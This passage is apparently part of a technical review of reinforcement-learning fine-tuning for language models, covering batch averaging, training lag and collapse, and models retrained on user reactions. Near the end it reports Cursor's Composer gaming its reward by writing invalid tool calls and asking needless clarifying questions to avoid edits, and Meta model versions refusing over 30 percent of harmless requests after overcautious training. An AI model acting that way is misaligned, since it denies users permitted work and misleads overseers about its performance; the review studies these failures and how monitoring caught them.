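With two responses per prompt, most of the computation is wasted. With 256 responses to a single prompt, nearly every round produces an update, but the policy learns about only one problem at a time. With eight, more than half of the responses contribute to the update, and they still cover 18 problems. Smaller groups waste less when the prompts are easier.

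A group with only one response has nothing to compare it with. In a related experiment, Xie and colleagues therefore generated eight responses, used all eight to calculate the advantage, and trained on only the first. This kind of single-response setting requires generating as many responses as a group of eight, but the model misses most of what it could learn from them.

Customers usually rate only one answer to each question, so the support chatbot would have to learn from many prompts with one rating each. One possible remedy is to compare each new response with stored results from earlier responses to the same prompt. Xie and colleagues found that one new response and seven stored ones per prompt worked as well as eight new ones, although only the new response was used in the update.

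But this is hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they compared one new response with seven other new ones and again trained only on the first, the Qwen model scored 48 percent on GSM8K, down from 56 percent when it trained on all eight. It isn't clear why stored responses would make a better comparison than new ones. The method also depends on the same prompts coming back, as they do in a fixed training set but not with most customer questions.

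### Where larger averages stop helping

The next table combines several of Xie and colleagues' experiments. It shows the percentage of test problems each model solved on its first try. Each column heading gives the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt.

| Model and test | 32 × 1 | 256 × 1 | 32 × 8 | 128 × 8 | 32 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 48 | 40 | 56 | 61 | 65 |
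| LLaMA, GSM8K | 56 | 54 | 64 | 62 | 63 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 65 | 66 | 71 | 71 | 73 |
| Qwen, MATH | 30 | 30 | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| LLaMA, MATH | 31 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 37 |
| OLMo, MATH | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| Average | 41.5 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 49.7 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 32 to 256 did not help when the model trained on only one response to each. With 32 prompts, going from one response per prompt to eight raised the average by 5 points, and going from eight to 64 added only 3 more.

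Using more responses per prompt raised accuracy on the training problems more than on the test problems. For LLaMA on MATH, going from one response to 64 raised training accuracy from 51 to 77 percent but test accuracy only from 31 to 37 percent. Raising the number of prompts from 256 to 2,048, with stored responses for comparison, improved test accuracy by another 1 to 5 points.

The models with larger batches were also trained on more responses in total, because Xie and colleagues measured progress by the number of rounds. Their gains could therefore come from more training as well as from better averages. The list of key settings leaves out the mini-batch size, so the largest batches may have involved several inner updates.

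Liu and colleagues at Meta saw much larger gains on content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a written policy. They trained with GRPO and varied the number of responses per prompt on two tasks. They do not name the score, but it is probably the one they use elsewhere in the paper, the share of violations the model catches when 90 percent of the posts it flags are real violations.

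| Responses per prompt | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On Task 2, the score stopped improving at about 32 responses per prompt. On Task 1, it stayed low through 16, rose steeply to a peak at 64 and was lower at 128. That drop may be due to chance, because the margins of error for Task 1 recall elsewhere in the paper are about ±0.1. The rise from 0.18 to 0.65 is too large to be due to chance.

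Liu and colleagues also varied the total batch size on Task 1. The score was 0.18 with a batch of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with both 2,048 and 4,096. They recommend at least 1,024 for stable training. However, these are final scores, so a low score could reflect either unstable training or slow learning. The two comparisons may also partly measure the same effect, since using more responses per prompt increases the total batch size unless the number of prompts falls.

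The choice of prompts can matter as much as their number. Liu and colleagues had a model answer each of 677 training examples six times, and its answers disagreed on 61 of them. Training on only those 61 gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. This fits the calculation about ties, because a prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong makes the batch larger without contributing to the update.

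### Updating after a single response

The most extreme per-episode schedule updates the policy after every response. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They trained each model on a single math problem, repeated throughout training, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and ran each setup five times.

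The schedule worked surprisingly well. After about 200 updates, LLaMA solved its training problem every time, up from about 10 to 20 percent of the time. LLaMA and Qwen also became more accurate on a large set of test problems, by as much as 50 percentage points. One problem can't teach that much mathematics, so the models probably learned mostly to give answers in the form the checker accepted. OLMo also learned to solve its training problem reliably, but its test accuracy fluctuated without improving.

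Hu and colleagues then averaged four responses per update. LLaMA needed only about 100 updates, but these used 400 responses instead of 200. Qwen saved a smaller share of its updates, so it needed even more extra responses. Neither model did better on the test problems, whereas averaging more responses did improve test accuracy in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The difference in training data may explain this, since a model that has mastered its only training problem can learn little else from averaging more responses to it.

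Single-response updates were much less reliable on very hard problems. Models that initially solved their training problem less than 5 percent of the time still learned to solve it, but their test accuracy then fell sharply and ended below where it started. The drop usually came when the model reached 100 percent on the training problem. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a GRPO-style advantage, which compared each response with three others but still trained on only one. This prevented the drop in two of five LLaMA runs and three of five Qwen runs.

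The comparison may have helped because it stops the updates once the problem is solved. If all four responses are correct, the advantage is zero, but a raw reward of 1 keeps pushing the policy toward the response it just sampled. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the same push did no visible harm on easier problems.

Subtracting a constant from every reward also kept both LLaMA and Qwen from learning their training problems. Hu and colleagues gave 0 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. In theory, this leaves the average update unchanged, but it greatly changes each individual update. If a model succeeds 10 percent of the time, nine out of ten updates now push it away from a wrong response without indicating a better one. These pushes cancel only when averaged over many responses, which cannot happen within an update based on a single response.

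### What larger averages cost

Averaging four times as many responses halves the noise, but generating them takes about four times as much computation. In Li and colleagues' experiments with the checker, one update from 1,024 responses took almost ten minutes on eight processors, and 300 updates took 388 processor-hours. Developers use inner updates largely to learn more from responses they have already generated. The single-update rule gives up that saving in computation, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often training with inner updates fails.

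Grading takes more computation when a program can't check the answer. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge the reasoning in each response against several criteria, and the judge's capacity limited how many responses per prompt they could use. Using more responses per prompt would not have replaced the judge, because the extra criteria were meant to correct a flaw in the reward. When they rewarded only the correct final label and format, the trained model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

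Few of these studies measured stability, so it is harder to say how much this spending improves it. Li and colleagues tracked entropy and gradient size, and Nohara and colleagues tracked response length and test scores throughout training. Hu and colleagues compared five runs of each setup, so their results show some of the spread due to chance. But Xie and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who provide most of the evidence on averaging more responses, mainly compared accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether it reduced jitter or made overcorrections less common.

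Averaging more responses per update also delays corrections when feedback comes from real users. If customers rate 500 of the chatbot's cases a day, collecting 1,024 ratings takes about two days, while collecting 32 takes about an hour and a half. If it takes 100 updates to remove a bad habit, the correction takes almost seven months with 1,024 ratings per update and about six days with 32. Averaging more responses makes the direction of each update more accurate, so training may need fewer updates or allow a higher learning rate. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, using four times as many responses per update at most halved the number of updates, so the correction still took at least twice as many responses in total.

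## Experiments on language models: learning from feedback on an older policy

Collecting more ratings delays an update, and feedback can also be out of date by the time an update uses it. Suppose an old version of the support chatbot runs a line test and then gives the customer a wrong instruction, so the case fails. Before the training program uses this case, other updates teach the chatbot the right instruction. Running the line test would now lead to a solved case, but the old score still counts against running it.

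PPO and GRPO correct only part of this mismatch. The probability ratio they apply to each word accounts for changes in how often the chatbot runs a line test, but not for changes in what it does after the test. *COPC* (2026) calls the uncorrected part advantage staleness and proposes a method that corrects both parts. On a search task, the method stayed stable while most other methods that train on old answers collapsed late in training. It kept its lead at a lag of 64 updates and ran 1.7 times as fast as PPO without lag.

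Developers accept lag because it saves time. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, timed two arrangements on six processors. When all six generated a batch of answers, waited for the slowest one and then trained, each update took 97 seconds. When four kept generating while the other two trained, an update took 26 seconds. In another experiment, however, the policy improved more slowly per update as they allowed older answers into training, and it improved most slowly at the largest limit, when answers could be up to eight updates old.

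### How lag and learning rate combine

Song and colleagues measured how much lag plain GRPO can tolerate at different learning rates. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 math problems, using eight answers to each of 256 problems per update. They varied only the learning rate η and the synchronization interval *S*, the number of updates before the policy that writes the answers is refreshed. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed. The first four rows are the same for both models, and the last comes from longer runs of the 3B model.

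| Learning rate | *S* = 8 | *S* = 16 | *S* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Not tested | Not tested | Stable |

The first law concerns which runs collapse. In the first four rows, every run with *S*η at or below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable and every run at or above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed, so the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as 1/*S*. In the longer runs, a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ was still stable, which narrows the range in which the threshold could lie.

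Suppose a developer trains the 3B model with *S* = 16 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The product of the two is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the run is stable. If the developer doubles *S* to 32 at the same learning rate, the product rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the run collapses after 320 updates. Halving the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁸ restores the original product, and Song and colleagues found this setting stable for about 1,400 updates. A rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ also worked, but it leaves little margin.

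If the learning rate is halved, the policy needs roughly twice as many updates to move the same distance. The developer ends up with about as many refreshes as before but generates twice as many answers. A longer interval is therefore worthwhile only if it saves enough idle time to make up for generating the extra answers.

The second law gives the time to collapse for runs that are unstable:

$$t_{\text{collapse}}\approx\frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

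Halving the learning rate doubles the time to collapse, whatever the refresh interval. The agreement in the table looks more exact than it is, because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when a refreshed policy began writing answers. With *S* = 32 and the highest learning rate, the policy could have failed at any point in the first 32 updates. But the collapse times were repeatable, since at each learning rate, three seeds of the 3B model with *S* = 32 collapsed at the same refresh.

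Together, the two laws explain why a lower learning rate may only postpone collapse. With *S* = 32, lowering the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ moves the collapse from update 160 to update 320. A developer who stopped at update 300 could see rising reward and wrongly conclude that the lower rate had solved the problem. A better test is to keep training well past the predicted collapse. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the formula would predict a collapse at update 400, but the run was still stable 1,000 updates later. Even that does not prove the run would never collapse, so Song and colleagues recommend testing a setting over the full intended run.

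They also trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of problems with *S* = 16. The model collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates, and was stable for about 800 updates at 10⁻⁷. Collapse times were again proportional to 1/η, but the constant was twice as large.

Other experiments fit the laws less well. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with plain GRPO and changed only the lag. Training collapsed around update 220 at a lag of 8, update 150 at 16 and update 130 at 32, so in their setup the collapse time did depend on lag. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and refreshed the writing policy every eight steps. Based on the Llama figures, training would be expected to collapse after 32 updates, but plain GRPO lasted until about step 429. The thresholds don't carry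 over from one setup to another, so developers have to measure their own.

### How small errors could build up

Song and colleagues propose the following explanation:

1. Just after a refresh, the policy that writes the answers is identical to the policy in training, so the average update has no error from lag.
2. Each update moves the trained policy further from the one writing the answers. This introduces an error whose maximum size grows with the learning rate times the lag. The error returns to zero at the next refresh.
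3. If the error pushes the policy in the direction it is already moving, the next update takes it further that way. When the learning rate times the lag is small, this push fades. Above a threshold, the drift sustains itself and can continue across refreshes.
4. The Adam optimizer rescales each step, so the drift settles at a roughly constant speed per unit of learning rate.
5. The policy eventually moves so far that the training objective no longer guides it reliably, and the reward collapses. If the distance and speed are about the same in every unstable run, the collapse time is proportional to 1/η.

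GRPO's division by the standard deviation is one possible source of the push in step 3. Suppose the policy solved a hard problem 10 percent of the time when it wrote the answers, and now solves it 20 percent of the time. If each answer is weighted correctly for its age, Song and colleagues' formula for groups of eight gives an update about 10 percent stronger than fresh answers would. This pushes the policy further in the direction it is already moving. On an easy problem where success has risen from 80 to 90 percent, the update is about 10 percent weaker, which slows the movement, as clipping also tends to do.

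Song and colleagues did not measure which of these effects was stronger in their runs, or whether the drift continued across refreshes. The two laws summarize measured collapses, but this explanation of them is still a hypothesis.

The first law resembles the formula for delayed corrections, in which doubling a long delay also roughly halves the largest stable gain. In that formula, the target stays fixed, each correction responds to an error measured at an old setting, and the system fails by swinging back and forth more and more widely. In GRPO, by contrast, the training program calculates each update from the current parameters, and only the answers and their scores are old. Lag changes which answers the program uses and how much weight it gives them. Song and colleagues also propose a different kind of failure, a steady drift in one direction.

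Their model surprisingly implies that averaging more answers could make a lagging policy less stable at the same learning rate, because averaging reduces the noise that helps to break up the drift. They did not test this, since they kept the batch size constant.

### Four ways to use old answers more safely

Xu and colleagues' remedy, gradient alignment control, monitors the updates for signs of drift. It measures the cosine similarity between each gradient and the previous one, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In training without lag, the similarity stayed close to 0. When training collapsed at a lag of 16, the similarity had begun rising around update 80, about 70 updates before the reward fell.

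Suppose the method's two thresholds are 0.05 and 0.30. If the similarity is below 0.05, the method applies the update unchanged. At 0.20, it scales the part of the gradient that repeats the previous direction down to a quarter of its size and keeps the rest. At 0.30 or more, it skips the update.

Yang and colleagues instead adjust the trust region for individual words. Their method ranks the words in a batch by how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from those of the policy that wrote the words, and it narrows the usual 20 percent clipping margin for the top tenth. A word just past the cutoff gets a margin of about 10 percent, and a word twice as far from the old policy on a logarithmic scale gets 4 percent. The narrower margin applies only to updates that would move the word's probability further away, so the policy can still move back freely.

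Li and colleagues reduce the lag itself. An answer falls behind the current model while it is being written, and again while it waits in a pool for training. If the model writes answers faster than the training program can use them, the pool fills up, and every update puts all the waiting answers one more version behind. Their method, PACE, discards the surplus, so if the pool holds 150 answers and the target is 100, it aims to discard a third.

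Discarding the oldest answers first would remove many long ones, which often come from harder problems. PACE therefore ranks answers by

$$\text{waiting lag}+w\times\text{generation lag}$$

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and is low when the policy, after a refresh, still gives similar probabilities to the part of the answer it had already written. For example, a long answer with a generation lag of 6, a waiting lag of 1 and a *w* of 0.1 scores 1.6. A short answer with a generation lag of 1 and a waiting lag of 4 scores at least 4, so PACE discards the short answer first, even though the long one is older overall.

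The fourth remedy limits the weight of stale groups. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that weighting each whole answer by its probability ratio would, in theory, remove the error from lag. But these ratios can become very large. If each word in a 1,000-word answer is 1 percent more likely under the current policy than under the older one, the answer's ratio is about 21,000, and that answer dominates the update.

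The method caps the average ratio in each group, at 1.28 in the experiments. Suppose four answers to a question have ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 4. The average is 1.6, so the method multiplies all four by 0.8. The group then has less influence on the update, but its answers keep their relative weights. An older method, TIC-GRPO, would drop the fourth answer because its ratio is above 1.28, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

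### How much accuracy the remedies restore

The table compares each remedy with ordinary training on old answers and, where possible, with training without lag. All figures are percentages of math problems solved. The tests differ from row to row, so the remedies can't be ranked by their final scores.

| Remedy | Model | Lag | No lag | Lag, no remedy | Lag, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
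| Gradient alignment control | Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 16 | 53.8 | 48.0 | 53.7 |
| Limits on waiting | Qwen3-8B | Varies | 41.1 | 36.3 | 41.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B with a code tool | Varies | 45.1 | 29.2 | 47.9 |
| Cap on group weight | Qwen3-1.7B | 32 | 63.3 | 45.2 | 60.8 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 128 | 63.3 | 35.3 | 59.0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 512 | 63.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| Adaptive trust region | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | Not tested | 31.5 | 32.7 |

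Gradient alignment control restored nearly all the lost accuracy at a lag of 16, and Xu and colleagues report stable training at lags from 4 to 32. It did not help in tests by He and colleagues with much longer lags, averaging about 140 to 160 updates. There it did about as well as plain GRPO on all three model sizes. On Qwen3-8B, the average scores were 35.6 and 36.1 percent.

One possible reason is that the control rarely acted, even if the policy was drifting. Song and colleagues found that, near their stability boundary, the similarity between gradients stayed low for most of the run and rose only shortly before the collapse. Noise also lowers the similarity, and He and colleagues averaged only 64 answers per update.

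PACE matched training without lag on single-response problems and did better on problems where the model could run code. Each update took 28 seconds, about two seconds more than training without a filter. However, Li and colleagues report each run's scores from the evaluation with the highest average on the same tests within 300 updates. The scores are therefore better evidence about peak accuracy than about stability.

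In He and colleagues' experiment, capping the group weight preserved most of the accuracy up to a lag of 128. At a lag of 512, it recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. But each run started with a queue of answers from the untrained model, so at that lag the first 512 of 800 updates used only those answers. No weighting method could have made them more varied or more skilled, so the low score partly reflects a lack of newer answers.

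Dropping answers with high ratios did as well as the cap at lags of 32 and 64, but at a lag of 128 it scored 55.4 percent, compared with 59.0 percent for the cap. At moderate lags, therefore, limiting the weight of whole answers seems to matter more than how the developer limits it.

The evidence for the adaptive trust region is weaker. The gain of about one percentage point in the table comes from a test of 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Stability is better evidence, since plain GRPO and GSPO, the variant shown in the table, both collapsed at a lag of 8, while the versions with adaptive margins did not. Adding a technique that keeps the model's internal routing the same during writing and training raised the best score at a lag of 8 to 34.8 percent, compared with 35.8 at a lag of 1. Yang and colleagues did not include a run without lag, so their results do not show how much of the total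 loss in score from lag the method recovers.

A lower learning rate might have achieved some of these gains more simply. He, Li and Yang and their colleagues used the same basic learning rate with and without their own remedies, although Song and colleagues' first law suggests that the rate should fall as lag grows. He and colleagues tested VCPO, a method that takes smaller steps when a few answers carry most of the weight and also uses a less noisy baseline. With lags averaging about 140 updates, VCPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 36.1 to 43.6 percent, while the cap on group weight reached 59.6 percent. The smaller steps may have helped, but VCPO also changes the baseline, and nobody in this comparison tuned plain GRPO's learning rate separately for each lag.

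Faster early learning did not reliably predict stability. He and colleagues also tested A-3PO, which loosens the limit on policy changes so that old answers can contribute more. On the 1.7B model, it scored 45.3 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for the group cap. On the 8B model, it again learned faster at first, but its reward fell to nearly zero around update 430, while the run with the group cap kept improving.

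## Models repeatedly retrained on their users' reactions

In the experiments on old answers, a program checked the math, so even a late score was usually correct. A chatbot that learns only from its users' reactions has no such check, and people often thank it for trying when it has failed. It also keeps learning for months, so one version's mistakes can shape the conversations that train the next.

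Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this process for up to a year at a time. The study followed 127 "lives", each the complete history of a small language model that worked by day and trained at night. Most of them took place in WebShop, a simulated online store, where every day followed the same cycle:

1. The model attempts 30 shopping requests, with at most 15 steps of searching and clicking for each.
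2. After each attempt, a simulated customer comments on the result or says nothing.
3. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
4. At night, the model makes 10 to 40 updates on the new lessons and the most recent old ones.
5. The next morning, the updated model takes an exam of 50 requests that it never trains on.

Training left the base model's 600 million parameters unchanged and adjusted only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. It made accepted attempts more likely, and the model learned little from the others, much as if each attempt had earned a reward of 1 if accepted and 0 otherwise. Each attempt therefore got a single verdict. A new version was released every day.

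### Early gains and later decay

Kongsilp first compared five setups, with five lives in each, that differed mainly in the judge. The exam score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the purchases match the requests.

| Judge | What decides whether an attempt becomes a lesson | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The store's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the customer chose to give, read without error | 42 |
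| Self | The model's review of its own attempt | 27 |
| Self with comments | The same review, plus the customer's words | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

On day 7, the self-judged lives averaged 55, not far below the oracle's 62. By day 14, every life under either form of self-judging scored lower than it had on day 7.

The decline persisted. Kongsilp ran five lives for a year with the judge that also saw the customer's words. Their average score rose from 15 to a peak of 52 around day 6, then fell back to 15 by day 14. After a year the average was 5, and three of the five lives scored 0. A single life with the oracle stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on.

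Smaller updates did not prevent the decline either. One of four adapter designs halved its learning rate every four days, reducing it to an eighth of its original value by the end of the second week. The averages for all four designs still fell, from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14.

In the self-judged lives, 17 to 47 percent of the lessons the model accepted were failed attempts. Since the model was also the judge, a night of training on failures could make it more likely to approve similar failures the next day. But Kongsilp did not isolate this cause. When the model's own review rejected an attempt, the model got a second try, and training also used the resulting pairs of better and worse attempts. The oracle lives had no second tries, so the second tries could explain part of the difference.

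Nearly all of the change in score came from the model's habit of buying something before it ran out of steps. Before training, it bought something in only 19 percent of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps in the others. With the oracle, it bought something in 99 percent of tasks by day 14, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the lives that collapsed, the model had stopped buying. The experiment therefore shows how a simple habit survives nightly training, and a subtler skill might behave differently.

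### When thanks for trying counts as success

Kongsilp trained a separate classifier to rate the customer's reaction so that the model would not grade itself, and kept the classifier frozen throughout each life. The first version was trained on the satisfaction labels in a single dataset, and it worked fairly well with customers who reacted plainly to the result. Four of the five lives with this version stood at 34 to 59 on day 14, although none had learned from more than seven attempts.

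Kongsilp then made the customers more realistic. When the model bought nothing, half of them gave up, often politely. One thanked the model warmly for trying to help and left without the shoes he had asked for. A second version of the classifier, trained on a larger model's labels, gave that reaction the top score with 92 percent confidence, so the model was trained on the failed attempt.

Three of the five lives with this classifier fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had learned from one, two or three polite give-ups that night. The other two reached 55 and 57, close to the oracle's 62.

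A small error rate did so much damage because failures were common at the start. If the model buys nothing in 24 of 30 attempts and half of those customers give up, the classifier reads about 12 give-ups on the first day. It mistook about 16 percent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, so about two of the 12 would become false lessons. A life with a classifier could learn from at most six attempts on the first night, so two false lessons could easily outnumber the true ones.

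The weighting made this worse. Every step of a lesson counted separately, so a failed attempt that used all 15 steps had five times the weight of a three-step purchase. Once the model had learned to wander around the store without buying, it failed more often, and customers responded politely to those failures. In the three collapsed lives, failures made up at least 96 percent of all lessons.

Kongsilp also tried training the model only after it had collected five new lessons, using the same classifier and counting each lesson once regardless of length. Two of five lives still ended between 0 and 3. This is close to a test of pooling, but it also changed the weighting, and the difference between two collapses and three could easily be chance.

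Changing the classifier helped more. The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then scored it. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints read as success from 15.8 to 1.0 percent. By the same rough calculation, about one life in eight would get a false lesson on the first night. One of the five lives did and collapsed. The other four reached 53 to 60 by day 14.

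### Clean lessons that still faded

Those four lives then declined as well. They stood at 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, even though failures made up only 2 to 10 percent of their lessons. The oracle lives still averaged 62.

Clear approval was rare, so these lives got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 under the oracle. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open and notes that lives with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks.

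One possible explanation is repeated training on old lessons. The nightly training set had room for about 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 new lessons a day, each one drops out after two or three nights, but at two a day it stays for more than three weeks. The model then keeps training on the same purchase long after the version that made it has been replaced. A life with the oracle restricted to two lessons a day would help test this.

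Across the 97 lives that ran under comparable conditions for 14 days and learned at least once, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. A value of −1 would mean that ordering the lives from the lowest share of failures to the highest also ordered them from the best final score to the worst. The correlation is weaker evidence of cause than its size suggests, because a life that has collapsed can only produce failures. Most of the correlation also comes from differences between judges. Among the self-judged lives, the share of failures was a poor predictor of which ones ended well.

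The first night gives better evidence because all lives began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used some version of the classifier, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

### When the customer cannot see the failure

Even a classifier that never misjudged a reaction would be limited by what the customer knows. Kongsilp's last experiment simulated customer service for airlines and shops, where the result is a change in a database that the customer never sees. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked the model warmly, although it had not completed the task. The classifier correctly classified the thanks as positive, so the model was trained on the failed attempt as if it had succeeded.

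About 80 percent of the lessons in this experiment were failures of this kind. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by models with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. This is the same problem as with the faulty checker that accepts wrong answers. Adding more customers would not solve it if they all lacked the same information.

The oracle also had problems, even though all its lessons were correct. About three quarters of them came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. The larger models' airline score rose from 28 to 35 percent, but their score on phone support, which they never practiced, fell from 32 to 10 percent. This suggests that a developer can reward only real successes and still make a model worse at tasks its users rarely ask for, though the evidence is tentative because there were only three lives per setup and no control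 run without training.

### A coding model released every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses a much shorter cycle with real users. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the simplest version of the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

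$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model earns more reward by staying silent when a suggestion has less than a 25 percent chance of being accepted. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent larger share of them. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones.

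In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. The new version then has to pass automatic tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor still described this practice on its website in August 2026.

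Cursor combines this short interval with a large pool of data. The reward is noisy, so small batches would show little progress. Because Cursor releases quickly, nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and raise the chance of pushing a behavior past the point where it stops helping. This fits the experiments on lag, but Jackson and colleagues do not report trying a longer interval.

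In an A/B test, they randomly assigned users to either an improved Composer 1.5 or the earlier version. The improved model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. The post doesn't give margins of error, the number of users or the length of the test. These figures suggest that the process as a whole works, but they don't show how much the five-hour interval contributes.

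### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It reads files and runs commands by writing requests called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Discarding examples with broken tool calls can make those calls more common, even though it doesn't reward them directly. If honest attempts at a hard task usually fail, training keeps making them less likely, so broken calls, the only response never penalized, become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as failures.

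In a second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it avoided risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. They report that the share of responses with edits would otherwise have dropped sharply.

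The incentive is the same as in Tab, where doing nothing earns 0 and a bad suggestion earns a negative reward. The programmers wanted Tab to stay silent, but the same kind of reward led Composer to avoid the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but harder to get away with, because people who are trying to finish their work will object. This argument holds only if those objections affect the reward. A programmer who politely answers an unnecessary question gives no sign that anything is wrong, and Cursor discovered the problem through its monitoring.

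Users now usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work alone for several hours before anyone looks at the result. They expect feedback on a complete outcome to be clearer, but there would be less of it. It would also come later, so on a five-hour retraining cycle, the next version could already be in use by the time users judge the previous one's work.

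### Why Meta kept thumbs-up ratings out of direct training

Meta released its models far less often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed the last eight between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks, and tested each against the then-current version for seven days. The goal was engagement, measured by how often people used the characters and how much they used them when they did.

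Seven of the eight versions raised both the frequency and the amount of usage. The exception was version 12, which left frequency nearly unchanged and lowered the amount by 2.9 percent. Before releasing it, Meta had used a reward model to compare its responses with its predecessor's. Version 12's response scored higher 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from users, a higher rate than any successful version's, but only 43.7 percent of the time on conversations from internal testers.

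Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy toward responses that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning and aim to keep the preference rate below 65 percent, ideally around 60. Limiting how far one version may beat the last works like a cap on step size, applied to a whole release. The exact limit is based on a single failure, though, so other developers would have to find their own.

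Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would give a thumbs up. These predictions agreed fairly well with the main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' comparisons. Nie and colleagues still judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the rating when the model asks a clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the final answer. The predicted rating therefore favors long answers over questions.
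- Many ratings come at the end of a conversation, when people are saying thank you and good night. This teaches the prediction model to favor flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A prediction model can do well by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the response.
- The prediction model relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the response.

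The first two are problems of credit assignment. The user gives a thumbs up to the whole conversation, but training attaches it to the last response. The same mistake can push a model in opposite directions. Meta's ratings would have discouraged clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many.

Meta still made some use of the ratings. When it chose the best of several responses as training examples, it ranked them partly by predicted reactions. This gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the predictions, because it never trains directly to raise them.

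### Swings from one Meta version to the next

Some behaviors also drifted and later moved back over the 15 versions. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and Meta reduced it over the next three versions by changing the instructions to annotators and the mix of training data. In tests on internal conversations, versions 5 and 6 refused more than 30 percent of harmless requests after overly cautious safety training. By version 15, the figure was around 20 percent. Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting. The swings also fit the definition of overcorrection, and each lasted more than one release.

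Past conversations may prolong such swings. In one experiment, researchers removed every emoji before the reward model scored a response, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 updates, because the model imitated the style of earlier turns. A version that uses many emojis leaves many in its users' conversations, and those conversations become training prompts for the next version.

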